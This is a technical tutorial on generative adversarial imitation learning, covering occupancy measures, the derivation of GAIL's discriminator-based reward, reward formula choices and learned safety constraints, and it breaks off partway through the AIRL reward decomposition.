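# Generative adversarial imitation learning: the discriminator as a learned reward and as a learned safety constraint

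## Learning from an expert: the task and its terms

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recorded examples of an expert doing it. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, one of the best-known imitation learning methods. GAIL trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the program's, and rewards the program for behaviour that the classifier labels as the expert's. Later researchers used the same kind of classifier to infer what a program should avoid from what an expert avoids.

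*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates that use with a cartoon of two bridges. Both lead to a goal, and reaching it sooner earns more reward. The lower bridge is shorter, but in the real world a lion sits on it. The expert knows about the lion and takes the upper bridge. The engineers train their agent in a simulator that has no lion, so it learns to take the lower bridge, and in the real world the lion eats it. The expert's route scores badly on the stated reward, and anyone who notices this can infer that something is wrong with the lower bridge without knowing what.

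### States, actions and rewards

The *state* s is the agent's situation at one moment, such as its position, and an *action* a is one of the things it can do there. After each action the environment moves to a new state, possibly at random. A *policy* π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, where π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in it. The *demonstrations* are the expert's recorded trajectories.

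A *reward* r(s,a) is a number that the designer attaches to each state-action pair. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so that a reward t steps after the start counts for γ^t times its face value. *Reinforcement learning* searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest expected total:

J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

If the next state depends only on the current state and action, this set-up is a Markov decision process. Some authors, including Ho and Ermon, minimise a "cost", which is a reward with its sign reversed. In work on constraints, the cost is a separate number that measures violations, and the word has that meaning from here on.

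Much of the theory behind GAIL deals with how often a policy visits each state-action pair. Ho and Ermon define the *occupancy measure* of a policy as

ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s | π)

In words: add up the probabilities of being in s at each step, discounting later steps, and multiply by the probability of choosing a there. Take an episode of two steps. At step 0 the agent stands at a fork and heads for the upper bridge with probability 0.8 and the lower one with probability 0.2. At step 1 it is on a bridge, where all it can do is cross, and then the episode ends. With γ = 0.9 the occupancy measures of this agent and of an expert who always goes by the upper bridge are:

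| State and action | Agent | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Fork, head for upper bridge | 0.8 | 1 |
| Fork, head for lower bridge | 0.2 | 0 |
| Upper bridge, cross | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.9 |
| Lower bridge, cross | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0 |

Each column sums to 1.9 rather than 1 because this definition does not normalise the measure. J(π) is the sum of every entry multiplied by its reward. If crossing the lower bridge has a reward of 10 and crossing the upper one has a reward of 6, J(π) is 0.72 × 6 + 0.18 × 10 = 6.12 for the agent and 5.4 for the expert.

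Dividing a state-action pair's entry in the occupancy measure by the total for its state gives the policy's probability of taking that action there. At the fork, this is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. An agent that matches the expert's occupancy measure therefore matches the expert's policy in the states the expert visits. For a state the expert never enters, the division is 0 by 0, so the demonstrations do not show what the expert would do there.

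### Copying the expert's actions

The simplest use of demonstrations is *behavioural cloning*, which fits a policy by supervised learning, with each recorded state as the input and the expert's action as the target. It needs neither a reward nor a simulator. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives the usual loss for a choice among a few actions as −ln π(a|s), which is small when the policy assigns the expert's action a high probability. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, the loss is the squared distance between the policy's action and the expert's.

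The policy is trained on the states that the expert reached. When it runs by itself, a small error, such as the misaligned grasp described in the survey *Physical AI* (2026), can put a robot in a state that no demonstration contains, where further errors are more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound on the resulting loss in performance that grows with the square of the episode's length. According to Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, a policy that errs with probability ε in the expert's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps.

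The square comes from a calculation in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020). If the learner never recovers from its first mistake, that mistake falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and spoils all T − t + 1 steps from t onward. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the expected loss is about 4.9 steps, compared with 0.1 if each mistake spoiled only its own step. At T = 200 the expected loss is about 18.8 steps, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss.

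Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for every state the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the answers so far. Mistakes then grow roughly in proportion to T, provided the expert could recover from the learner's errors within a few steps. DAgger requires the expert to be available throughout training. GAIL needs only a fixed set of demonstrations from the expert, but the agent has to practise in the environment.

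Foster, Block and Misra (2024), however, prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning with the logarithmic loss above need not get worse as episodes get longer, provided that an episode's total reward stays within a fixed range, the class of candidate policies does not grow more complex with episode length, and this class contains the expert's policy. For continuous actions, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error of a smooth, deterministic policy can grow exponentially with episode length, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. Their result covers every method that learns from demonstrations alone, without further practice in the environment. Demonstrations that spread widely enough avoid the problem, and their experiments suggest that policies that commit to several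 actions at a time can avoid it too.

Cloning nonetheless underlies today's large-scale robot control, and Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, question whether compounding error explains all its failures. On two simulated manipulation tasks with unlimited fresh demonstrations, policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, while policies that committed to 25 actions at a time worked. Compounding could account for this, since a policy that chooses less often has fewer chances to err. But Park and Levine cite an experiment by Lazzati and colleagues in which a policy that chose at every step, from an out-of-date observation, did as well as one that committed to several actions. The T² bound is thus a weaker argument against cloning than it seemed in 2016. Ho and Ermon's more practical objection, that cloning tends to succeed only with a lot of data, matters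 most where demonstrations are scarce and the learner can practice easily.

### Inferring a reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward that would make the expert's behaviour optimal. An agent can then train on that reward. Because the learned reward ranks whole trajectories, the agent can learn to recover from mistakes, whereas a cloned policy is trained only to match the expert's individual choices.

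Behaviour does not pin the reward down, however. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), called this degeneracy: a large set of rewards makes the same policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to three causes:

- A reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's.
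- Multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it in every state, leaves the best policy as it was. An agent has no reason to care whether its pay comes in dollars or cents. (Amin and Singh assume episodes that never end. If the agent can end an episode, a constant bonus per step is a reason to prolong it.)
- The behaviour may be too little evidence. The expert's detour fits a penalty on the lower bridge, and it fits a bonus for the view from the upper one just as well.

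Observing the expert in another environment, such as one with a third bridge, could distinguish the penalty from the bonus, but no amount of observation can rule out the constant reward or determine the reward's units.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses the ambiguity that remains even with unlimited data, and points out that it is often harmless. Someone who only wants a good policy can use any reward that has the same optimal policies as the true one. The ambiguity causes harm when someone uses the learned reward in a new environment, where the penalty and the bonus make different routes optimal.

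Inverse reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computation. To test a candidate reward, the classic algorithms train an agent on it, compare the agent with the expert, adjust the reward and train again. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) call this counter-intuitive, since it solves the easier problem of imitation by repeatedly solving the harder problem of reinforcement learning. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a tree that forks in two at every step. The expert always goes left, and the true reward is on the leftmost leaf. A wrong guess at the reward may put reward on another leaf, which the agent then has to find. A tree 20 steps deep has 2^20 leaves, about a million, and each new guess can require a new search. Swamy and colleagues shorten the search by using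 the distribution of states that the expert visits. GAIL avoids fully training an agent for each candidate reward by updating the reward and the policy in turn.

Ho and Ermon start from a form of inverse reinforcement learning that also favours more random policies. The *entropy* of a policy measures how random its choices are. It is the expected discounted sum of −ln π(a|s), which is zero if the policy always takes the same action in a given state and grows as the choices become more even. Adding entropy to the reward discourages the agent from settling too early on one way of acting.

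### Classifiers and adversarial training

A *binary classifier* estimates which of two classes an input belongs to. A neural network computes a score z, which can be any number, and the *sigmoid* function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps it to a value between 0 and 1 that can be read as the probability of the first class. Scores of −2, 0 and 2 become 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88. Training minimises the *cross-entropy loss*, which for an output D is −ln D on an example of the first class and −ln(1 − D) on an example of the second. An output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the example belongs to the first class and 2.30 if it belongs to the second, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

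A *generative adversarial network* trains such a classifier against a second network, the generator, which turns random noise into fake samples, such as pictures. The classifier, or *discriminator*, learns to tell the fakes from real samples. Training adjusts the discriminator to push its output on fakes towards 0, and adjusts the generator to push that output towards 1. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) compares the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to the police, since the counterfeiter must make money that nobody can tell from genuine money. Ideally, training ends when the fakes follow the same distribution as the real samples and the discriminator can do no better than output 0.5. In GAIL, the policy replaces the generator, and state-action pairs replace the pictures.

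### Rewards, costs and budgets

A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost c(s,a) and a budget α to an ordinary Markov decision process. The agent maximises J(π) among policies whose expected discounted cost, J^c(π), is at most α. Suppose crossing the lower bridge costs 1 and everything else costs 0. From the table above, the agent's expected discounted cost is 0.18 and the expert's is 0. A budget of 0.18 therefore allows the agent's policy, which meets the lion on one trip in five, while a budget of 0 allows only the expert's route.

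A *hard constraint* must hold on every trajectory, while a *soft constraint* must hold only on average across trajectories. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with the rule "do not use more than 3 units of energy". Four trips that use 1, 2, 3 and 6 units satisfy the soft version because they average 3 units, but the last trip violates the hard version by using twice the limit.

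Anwar and colleagues use hard constraints because safety rules and physical limits often take that form. Gaurav and colleagues object that when outcomes are partly random, an agent can rarely reduce the probability of a violation to zero. They add that soft constraints can allow for noisy sensors and the expert's mistakes. The choice depends on what the rule protects. A soft constraint, which limits the average, is sensible for energy use but poor for encounters with lions, because a single encounter can be fatal.

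The cost is often harder to write by hand than the reward. Anwar and colleagues observe that most rewards have the form "do this task while not doing these other things". The task may be a single quantity, such as a car's travel time. The other things form an open-ended list, from traffic rules to the safety of passers-by, that people seldom spell out because they take it for granted. A designer can therefore supply the task as a *nominal reward*, which leaves out the constraints the expert respects, and use demonstrations to learn those constraints.

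Fixing the nominal reward removes some of the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning, since any behaviour the reward fails to explain is assumed to come from a constraint. Gaurav and colleagues make this assumption because it is difficult to tell from behaviour alone whether an expert is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both. If the expert took the upper bridge for the view, and the nominal reward does not account for views, the method will mistake that preference for a constraint.

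## Training a discriminator against the agent

GAIL assumes less than the constraint methods do. It has demonstrations but no reward, so a classifier's output serves as the reward. Ho and Ermon derived that classifier from inverse reinforcement learning, and the derivation determines what its output means.

### From inferring a reward to matching visits

The derivation treats inferring a reward and training an agent on it as two stages of one problem. With rewards in place of costs, the first stage in Ho and Ermon is

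maximise over r: Σ ρ_E r − max over π [ Σ ρ_π r + H(π) ] − ψ(r)

The sums run over all state-action pairs, and ρ_E and ρ_π are the occupancy measures of the expert and the agent. The first term is the expert's expected total reward. The bracket is the most any policy can collect, counting its entropy H(π) as a bonus. The last term, ψ(r), is a *regulariser*, a penalty that the researcher chooses in order to rule out rewards that are implausible or fit the data too closely.

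The second stage returns the policy that does best in the bracket. Over both stages, then, the reward pushes the whole expression up and the policy pushes it down. Ho and Ermon prove that for any convex ψ the order of the two makes no difference: choosing the policy first and letting the reward respond leads to the same policy. Their proof covers finite sets of states and actions. With the order swapped, the problem is

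minimise over π: max over r [ Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π) r − ψ(r) ] − H(π)

Apart from the entropy term, the objective depends on the policy only through the difference between its occupancy measure and the expert's. The two stages therefore produce a policy that visits roughly the same state-action pairs as the expert, and ψ determines how the mismatch is measured.

Without a regulariser, any mismatch between the agent's and the expert's occupancy measures makes the maximum infinite. In the two-bridge example, the agent's occupancy measure for heading to the lower bridge is 0.2 and the expert's is 0, so the expert's minus the agent's is −0.2. A reward of −1,000 for that pair adds 200 to the bracket, a reward of −1,000,000 adds 200,000, and so on without limit. The solution therefore has to match the expert's occupancy measure exactly at every state-action pair.

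Matching the expert's occupancy measure exactly would be ideal if it were known, but in practice there is only a finite set of demonstrations. A walking robot never passes through the same joint angles and speeds twice, so almost every state-action pair has an estimated occupancy of zero, including pairs the expert would have visited in a longer recording. Matching this estimate exactly would forbid the agent from visiting any of those pairs. It would also impose one equation per state-action pair, far too many for a policy network to satisfy.

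Earlier methods, known as *apprenticeship learning*, went to the other extreme and allowed only rewards that are weighted sums of a few hand-picked features. They looked for a policy that does as well as the expert on all of those rewards. This works in large environments, but only if someone has picked the right features. If the only feature in the bridge example is whether the agent reaches the goal, an agent that gets there by any route scores the same as the expert, so the method doesn't change its route.

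### The regulariser that yields a classifier

Ho and Ermon wanted a regulariser that allows almost any reward but still copes with limited data. Theirs accepts every reward function that is positive everywhere, and charges the following amount for each pair in the demonstrations:

g(r) = r − ln(1 − e^(−r))

The penalty is 2.45 for a reward of 0.1, falls to its minimum of 1.39 at a reward of 0.69, and rises to 3.05 at a reward of 3. It strongly discourages assigning near-zero rewards to the expert's actions, and more gently discourages assigning very large ones.

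This odd-looking formula makes the algebra collapse. Inside the bracket, each expert visit now contributes r − g(r), which equals ln(1 − e^(−r)), and each agent visit contributes −r. Write D for 1 − e^(−r), which lies between 0 and 1 because r is positive. The two contributions become ln D and ln(1 − D), and the bracket is

max over D: Σ ρ_E ln D + Σ ρ_π ln(1 − D)

This is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed, for a classifier that labels the expert's pairs 1 and the agent's pairs 0. Searching for a reward has turned into training a classifier. With a weight λ on the entropy, GAIL's full objective is

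min over π, max over D: E_expert[ln D(s,a)] + E_agent[ln(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π)

Ho and Ermon label the agent 1 and the expert 0, so their formulas have D where the formulas here have 1 − D. Santana notes that most modern implementations label the expert 1.

Solving D = 1 − e^(−r) for r gives r = −ln(1 − D), which is the reward GAIL gives the agent. Other reward formulas, such as ln D, are also in use and create different incentives. Ho and Ermon show that any strictly decreasing convex classification loss, not only cross-entropy, yields a regulariser in the same way, and each loss leads to a different measure of the mismatch between agent and expert.

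### The optimal discriminator

If D can take a separate value at every state-action pair, the maximum can be found one pair at a time. At each pair the quantity to maximise is ρ_E ln D + ρ_π ln(1 − D). Its derivative with respect to D is ρ_E/D − ρ_π/(1 − D), which is zero when

D*(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) / (ρ_E(s,a) + ρ_π(s,a))

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proved the same formula for real and generated samples. Some values:

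| Expert's occupancy ρ_E | Agent's occupancy ρ_π | D* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

A discriminator output of 2/3 means that the expert visits a state-action pair twice as often as the agent. The output depends only on this ratio, so the pair may not be a good one, and the expert may rarely visit it. For example, occupancies of 0.002 for the expert and 0.001 for the agent give 2/3. Where neither goes, the formula is 0 divided by 0, and Goodfellow and colleagues leave the discriminator undefined. A neural network still returns a number for such a pair, but no training example directly constrains that number.

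Baram, Anschel and Mannor (2016), in *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, split the comparison into a part about actions and a part about states:

D*/(1 − D*) = [ π_E(a|s) / π(a|s) ] × [ ρ_E(s) / ρ_π(s) ]

On the upper bridge the only possible action is to cross, so the first factor is 1. The second is 0.9/0.72 = 1.25, because the expert reaches the bridge more often than the agent does, and D* is 1.25/2.25, or 0.56. GAIL therefore rewards the agent partly for being in places where the expert tends to be. Behavioural cloning has no term that rewards a straying agent for returning to those places.

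The formula assumes that the two sets of pairs carry equal weight in training. Ho and Ermon ensure this by averaging over each set separately. Santana pools the two sets and draws small batches from the mixture, so the larger set carries more weight. With 4,000 expert pairs and 50,000 agent pairs, the discriminator's best output against a perfect imitator is 4,000/54,000, about 0.07, instead of 0.5. Interpreting a discriminator's raw output therefore requires knowing which method the code uses.

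Substituting D* back into the objective gives the best score any classifier can reach against the current agent. Scale both occupancy measures so that they sum to 1, and call them P and Q. Goodfellow and colleagues show that the best score is

−ln 4 + 2 · JSD(P, Q)

The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD) measures how far apart two distributions P and Q are. It is defined as JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2. It is 0 only when the distributions are identical, and ln 2, about 0.69, when they do not overlap. For the agent that takes the upper bridge four times in five, it is 0.07. With λ = 0, a policy that minimises GAIL's objective minimises the JSD between its own occupancy measure and the expert's.

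*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) specifies that the result holds for an unrestricted discriminator, one that can be any function. On a finite sample, this freedom would bring back the problem that the regulariser was meant to solve, because the discriminator could output 1 on every recorded expert pair and 0 on every recorded agent pair, however good the imitation was. The theory explains what GAIL aims at, but GAIL works on limited data because its discriminator is a network of modest size that gives similar outputs for similar inputs, and because it is never trained to completion.

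### The training loop

GAIL begins with the demonstrations, a policy network and a discriminator network. It then repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs it produces.
2. Adjust the discriminator's weights to raise D on the demonstrations and lower it on the agent's new pairs.
3. Give each of the agent's pairs the reward −ln(1 − D).
4. Adjust the policy slightly, so that actions followed by high total rewards become more probable.

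The demonstrations are used only in step 2. The policy never trains directly on the expert's actions, which affect it only through the reward.

Santana illustrates one round with made-up scores. The discriminator gives an expert trajectory 0.9 and the agent's trajectory 0.3. After the policy update, the agent's trajectory scores 0.7. The discriminator then trains on the new behaviour and lowers that score to 0.5. This last step changes only the discriminator, so the agent's score falls even though its behaviour stays the same.

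For step 4, Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the action probabilities may change in one update. This limit protects the policy from noisy estimates of how to improve it. It also helps the discriminator because, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, alternating updates keep a discriminator close to its optimum only as long as the generator changes slowly. They prove convergence for an idealised version in which the discriminator reaches its optimum every time and the generated distribution can be adjusted directly. Neither condition holds when the discriminator and generator are neural networks, so GAIL has no such guarantee.

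### Why the policy needs reinforcement learning

In an ordinary generative adversarial network, the generator trains by *backpropagation*, which applies the chain rule backwards through a network to find how each weight affects the result. This works because the discriminator's output depends smoothly on the generated picture, which depends smoothly on the generator's weights. A single backward pass is enough to find how to change every weight to make the picture more convincing.

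In GAIL, the chain of derivatives from the discriminator to the policy's weights breaks in two places, as Baram and colleagues explain. First, the agent samples its action at random from the probabilities the policy network outputs, so the action has no direct derivative with respect to the weights. Second, the environment returns the next state without a formula for how that state would have changed if the action had been slightly different. Even if a perfect discriminator recognizes that taking the lower bridge is unlike the expert, derivatives alone cannot trace that result back to the choice at the fork.

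Reinforcement learning gets round the gap by trial and error. It estimates the direction of improvement as the average, over recorded pairs, of

∇ ln π(a|s) × Q(s,a)

Here ∇ ln π(a|s) is the change in the weights that makes action a more probable in state s, and Q(s,a) is the discounted total reward that follows. With the optimal discriminator for the agent that chooses the upper bridge with probability 0.8, heading for the upper bridge earns 0.81 at the fork and another 0.81 on the bridge, or 1.54 after discounting. Heading for the lower bridge earns 0. The update therefore makes the upper bridge more probable, and it can be computed without knowing how the environment works. The estimate is noisy because it depends on which actions the agent happened to try, so averaging out the noise takes many trajectories.

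Baram and colleagues instead restore the chain of derivatives. They write each action as a mean plus scaled random noise, which lets derivatives pass through the sampling step, and they train a second network to predict the next state, which lets derivatives pass through the environment. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) notes that this model-based version uses an exact gradient but only an approximate environment, whereas GAIL approximates the gradient in the real environment. Errors in the learned model can bias the gradient so badly that training may not converge.

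On a simulated hopping robot with four demonstrations, the model-based version scored 3,670 and GAIL 3,614. This comparison means little because Baram and colleagues copied GAIL's scores from the 2016 paper, where each demonstration had about 50 steps, while their own demonstrations had 1,000. Both methods also outscored the expert, which made it hard to distinguish between them.

### An output relative to the current agent

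D* depends on ρ_π, so it changes whenever the agent does. The next table shows the optimal discriminator's output for the upper-bridge pairs in the bridge example as the agent improves.

| Agent's probability of the upper bridge | D* | Reward, −ln(1 − D*) | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 1.79 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |

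As the agent's imitation improves, it receives less reward for the same correct choice. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), which trained agents to follow language instructions in a simulated room, lists this as a difference between GAIL and traditional inverse reinforcement learning, whose learned reward does not change with the imitator. Discriminator outputs from different points in training, or from separate runs, are not comparable.

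When the agent matches the expert perfectly, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for both the expert's and the agent's state-action pairs, as *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) notes. The reward is then 0.69 everywhere the agent goes, so a new agent trained from scratch on this final discriminator would get no guidance from it in those places. GAIL's reward is useful during training because the discriminator keeps updating against the agent's current mistakes. In *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017) therefore treat the reward as a surrogate that may differ greatly from what the expert was optimising but still steers the agent towards the part of the state space the expert visits.

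As long as the agent sometimes visits the lower bridge, D* there is 0 and the reward is 0. Once the agent stops, neither it nor the expert goes there, so D* becomes 0 divided by 0 and fresh training data contain no examples of the bridge. The network's output there may stay low, or later updates made for other reasons may raise it. If the output rises and the agent returns, the next round of training corrects both. That correction is no longer available if someone freezes the discriminator at the end of training and keeps it as a record of what the expert avoided. By then, the discriminator has gone longest without training examples from the places the agent learned to avoid early.

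### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. In three small, classic tasks, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart, swing up a two-link pendulum (acrobot), or drive an underpowered car up a hill. The other six used the physics simulator MuJoCo and ranged from Reacher, a two-jointed arm that has to touch a target, to Humanoid, a 3D body that has to walk and has 376 observed quantities and 17 controls. Ho and Ermon trained the expert policies with TRPO on the true reward, and each demonstration was a stretch of about 50 state-action pairs.

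The baselines were behavioural cloning, feature expectation matching and game-theoretic apprenticeship learning. The last two are apprenticeship methods with hand-picked features, and they used the same policy network as GAIL and the same amount of interaction with the environment.

The table below shows the published scores for cloning and GAIL on the MuJoCo tasks, rescaled so that a random policy gets 0% and the expert gets 100%.

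| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −4% | 101% |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 84% | 108% |
| Hopper | 4 | 1% | 101% |
| Hopper | 25 | 95% | 100% |
| Walker | 4 | 0% | 73% |
| Walker | 25 | 24% | 102% |
| Ant | 4 | 39% | 76% |
| Ant | 25 | 77% | 98% |
| Humanoid | 80 | 13% | 107% |
| Humanoid | 240 | 59% | 108% |
| Reacher | 4 | 82% | −61% |
| Reacher | 18 | 98% | 89% |

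GAIL reached at least 70% of the expert's performance in almost every test, often with only a few demonstrations. On Humanoid it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behavioral cloning stayed below 60% of the expert's performance even with 240 demonstrations. The apprenticeship methods did well on Hopper, where feature matching also equalled the expert with four demonstrations, but they did worse than random actions on Ant. This fits the worry that hand-picked features work only when they happen to capture the task.

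On Reacher, cloning outperformed GAIL. With four demonstrations, cloning already reached 82%, while GAIL did worse than a random policy. Adding a small entropy term, with λ = 0.001, raised GAIL to 28%. Ho and Ermon used no entropy term on any other task. They do not explain why cloning did better on Reacher, but a reaching movement is short and leaves little time for the compounding errors that GAIL was meant to fix.

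The scores support the broad claim better than they support fine comparisons. Ho and Ermon write that GAIL always beat the baselines on the three classic tasks, but their figures show ties on the pole-balancing task, and feature matching slightly ahead at three of the four dataset sizes on the hill-climbing task. On Walker, cloning reached 89% with 11 demonstrations but only 19% with 18, which looks more like luck in training than an effect of extra data. Ho and Ermon average over seven training runs on the classic tasks and Reacher, but don't mention repeating runs for the five walking and running tasks, where GAIL's lead was largest. Chance probably doesn't explain a gap as wide as 108% against 59%, but it could explain a gap of a few points.

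The experts were also neural networks of the kind that GAIL trains, which behave more consistently than people. Kuefler and colleagues applied GAIL to human driving, using 45 minutes of recorded traffic from each of two Californian highways. Their policies, some of which had a memory of earlier observations, drove a simulated car among replayed traffic for ten seconds at a time. The policies reproduced features of human driving such as the rate of lane changes, and did better than rule-based controllers and models fitted directly to the drivers' actions.

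GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. On Humanoid, the smallest dataset held about 4,000 expert state-action pairs, but training ran for 1,500 rounds of 50,000 agent pairs each, or 75 million in all. A physical robot making ten decisions a second would need 87 days of continuous operation to collect that many. Ho and Ermon wrote that GAIL needed about as much interaction as TRPO had needed to train the expert from the true reward, and suggested starting from a policy trained by behavioral cloning to reduce it. Later methods such as *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) needed less interaction because they reused old experience.

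For now, this much practice usually requires a simulator, which may not include the lion. That is less of a problem for GAIL than for an agent trained only on the stated reward, because the discriminator's output for crossing the lower bridge is near 0 whether or not the simulator penalizes it.

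## Turning the discriminator's output into a reward

The discriminator outputs a probability, D, but reinforcement learning needs a reward. Ho and Ermon derive the reward −ln(1 − D). Any other formula that rises with D also gives higher rewards to pairs that resemble the expert's. Two common alternatives are ln D and the sum of ln D and Ho and Ermon's reward, ln D − ln(1 − D).

### Three formulas

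| D | −ln(1 − D) | ln D | ln D − ln(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | −0.01 | 4.60 |
| Range | 0 to ∞ | −∞ to 0 | −∞ to ∞ |

The first formula is never negative and the second is never positive. The third can be positive or negative and crosses 0 at D = 0.5. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) calls the third a neutral reward.

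ln D is a penalty because D is a probability, and the logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0. A pair that is certainly the expert's costs nothing. A pair with D = 0.1 costs 2.30, and each further factor of ten costs another 2.30, without limit. An agent trained on ln D never earns anything and can only keep its losses small.

The formulas also differ in which pairs they separate most: ln D varies most among bad pairs, where D is near 0, and −ln(1 − D) among good pairs, where D is near 1. Raising D from 0.01 to 0.1 increases ln D by 2.30 but −ln(1 − D) by only 0.10. The two increases are swapped when D rises from 0.9 to 0.99.

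For the agent that takes the upper bridge four times in five, −ln(1 − D) gives a reward of 0 on the lower bridge, so the agent isn't penalized for meeting the lion. Under ln D, the reward is −0.59 per step on the upper bridge and negative infinity on the lower one. In practice the penalty is finite, because a real network never outputs exactly 0, and programmers often cap the reward as well. Some constraint-learning methods add the logarithm of a discriminator's output to a known reward because the penalty is so severe.

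Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, also write the formulas in terms of the discriminator's score z, the number that the sigmoid turns into D. The first is ln(1 + e^z), the second is −ln(1 + e^(−z)), and the third is just z. At the optimum, the third formula has a simple meaning:

ln D* − ln(1 − D*) = ln ρ_E(s,a) − ln ρ_π(s,a)

A state-action pair that the expert visits twice as often as the agent gets a reward of ln 2, or 0.69. A pair that the expert visits half as often as the agent gets a reward of −0.69, and one that both visit equally often gets 0.

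The average of this reward over the agent's own visits is the negative of the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, Σ ρ_π ln(ρ_π/ρ_E), with both measures scaled to sum to 1. An agent trained on it therefore minimises that divergence, whereas one trained on −ln(1 − D) minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite if the agent does something the expert never does, such as taking the lower bridge. Orsini and colleagues point out that these correspondences assume episodes of equal length, and this assumption matters a great deal.

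### Which class is labelled 1

Ho and Ermon's algorithm has the agent minimise a cost of log D, where D is the probability that a pair came from the agent. Reversing the sign of this cost gives the first formula, although their notation makes it look like the second with the wrong sign. If a pair has a 0.9 chance of being the expert's, their D is 0.1 and the cost is ln 0.1 = −2.30. The reward is therefore 2.30, which in the notation used here is −ln(1 − 0.9), as in the table. Their cost is negative everywhere, so the reward is positive everywhere.

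A programmer who copies "log D" from the 2016 paper but labels the expert 1 can go wrong in two ways. If the programmer uses log D as a reward, it still favours the expert's behaviour but has the opposite sign from Ho and Ermon's reward. Minimising it as a cost trains the agent to behave as differently from the expert as possible.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* uses Ho and Ermon's labels in its training objective and the opposite labels in its reward formulas. Jena and colleagues list ln D as one of two common reward choices, while Orsini and colleagues had not encountered it in the literature. Mixed labels may explain part of that disagreement. Whatever the notation, the reward should be higher for a typical demonstration pair than for a random one, and a programmer can check this directly.

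### The reward in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

The third formula belongs to adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a method that Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed to recover a reward that outlasts training. In GAIL, a single network produces D. In AIRL's basic form, the discriminator is

D(s,a) = e^f(s,a) / (e^f(s,a) + π(a|s))

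Here f is a learned network, and π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy assigns to action a in state s, which the program can look up. Substituting this discriminator into the third formula gives a reward of f − ln π(a|s). The average of −ln π(a|s) over the policy's choices is the policy's entropy, so the agent maximises f while keeping its choices varied.

Suppose the expert takes an action with probability 0.8 and f has converged to ln 0.8. When the agent takes that action with probability 0.2, D is 0.8 and the reward is 1.39. When the agent's probability reaches 0.8, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0. The discriminator's output is then uninformative, as in GAIL, but f is still ln 0.8, which reflects the expert's preference.

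It records this preference in a form that may be useless elsewhere. At the optimum, f is the logarithm of the expert's own action probabilities, so it favours turning left at a corner because the expert turned left there. If someone moves the wall, left may be wrong. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

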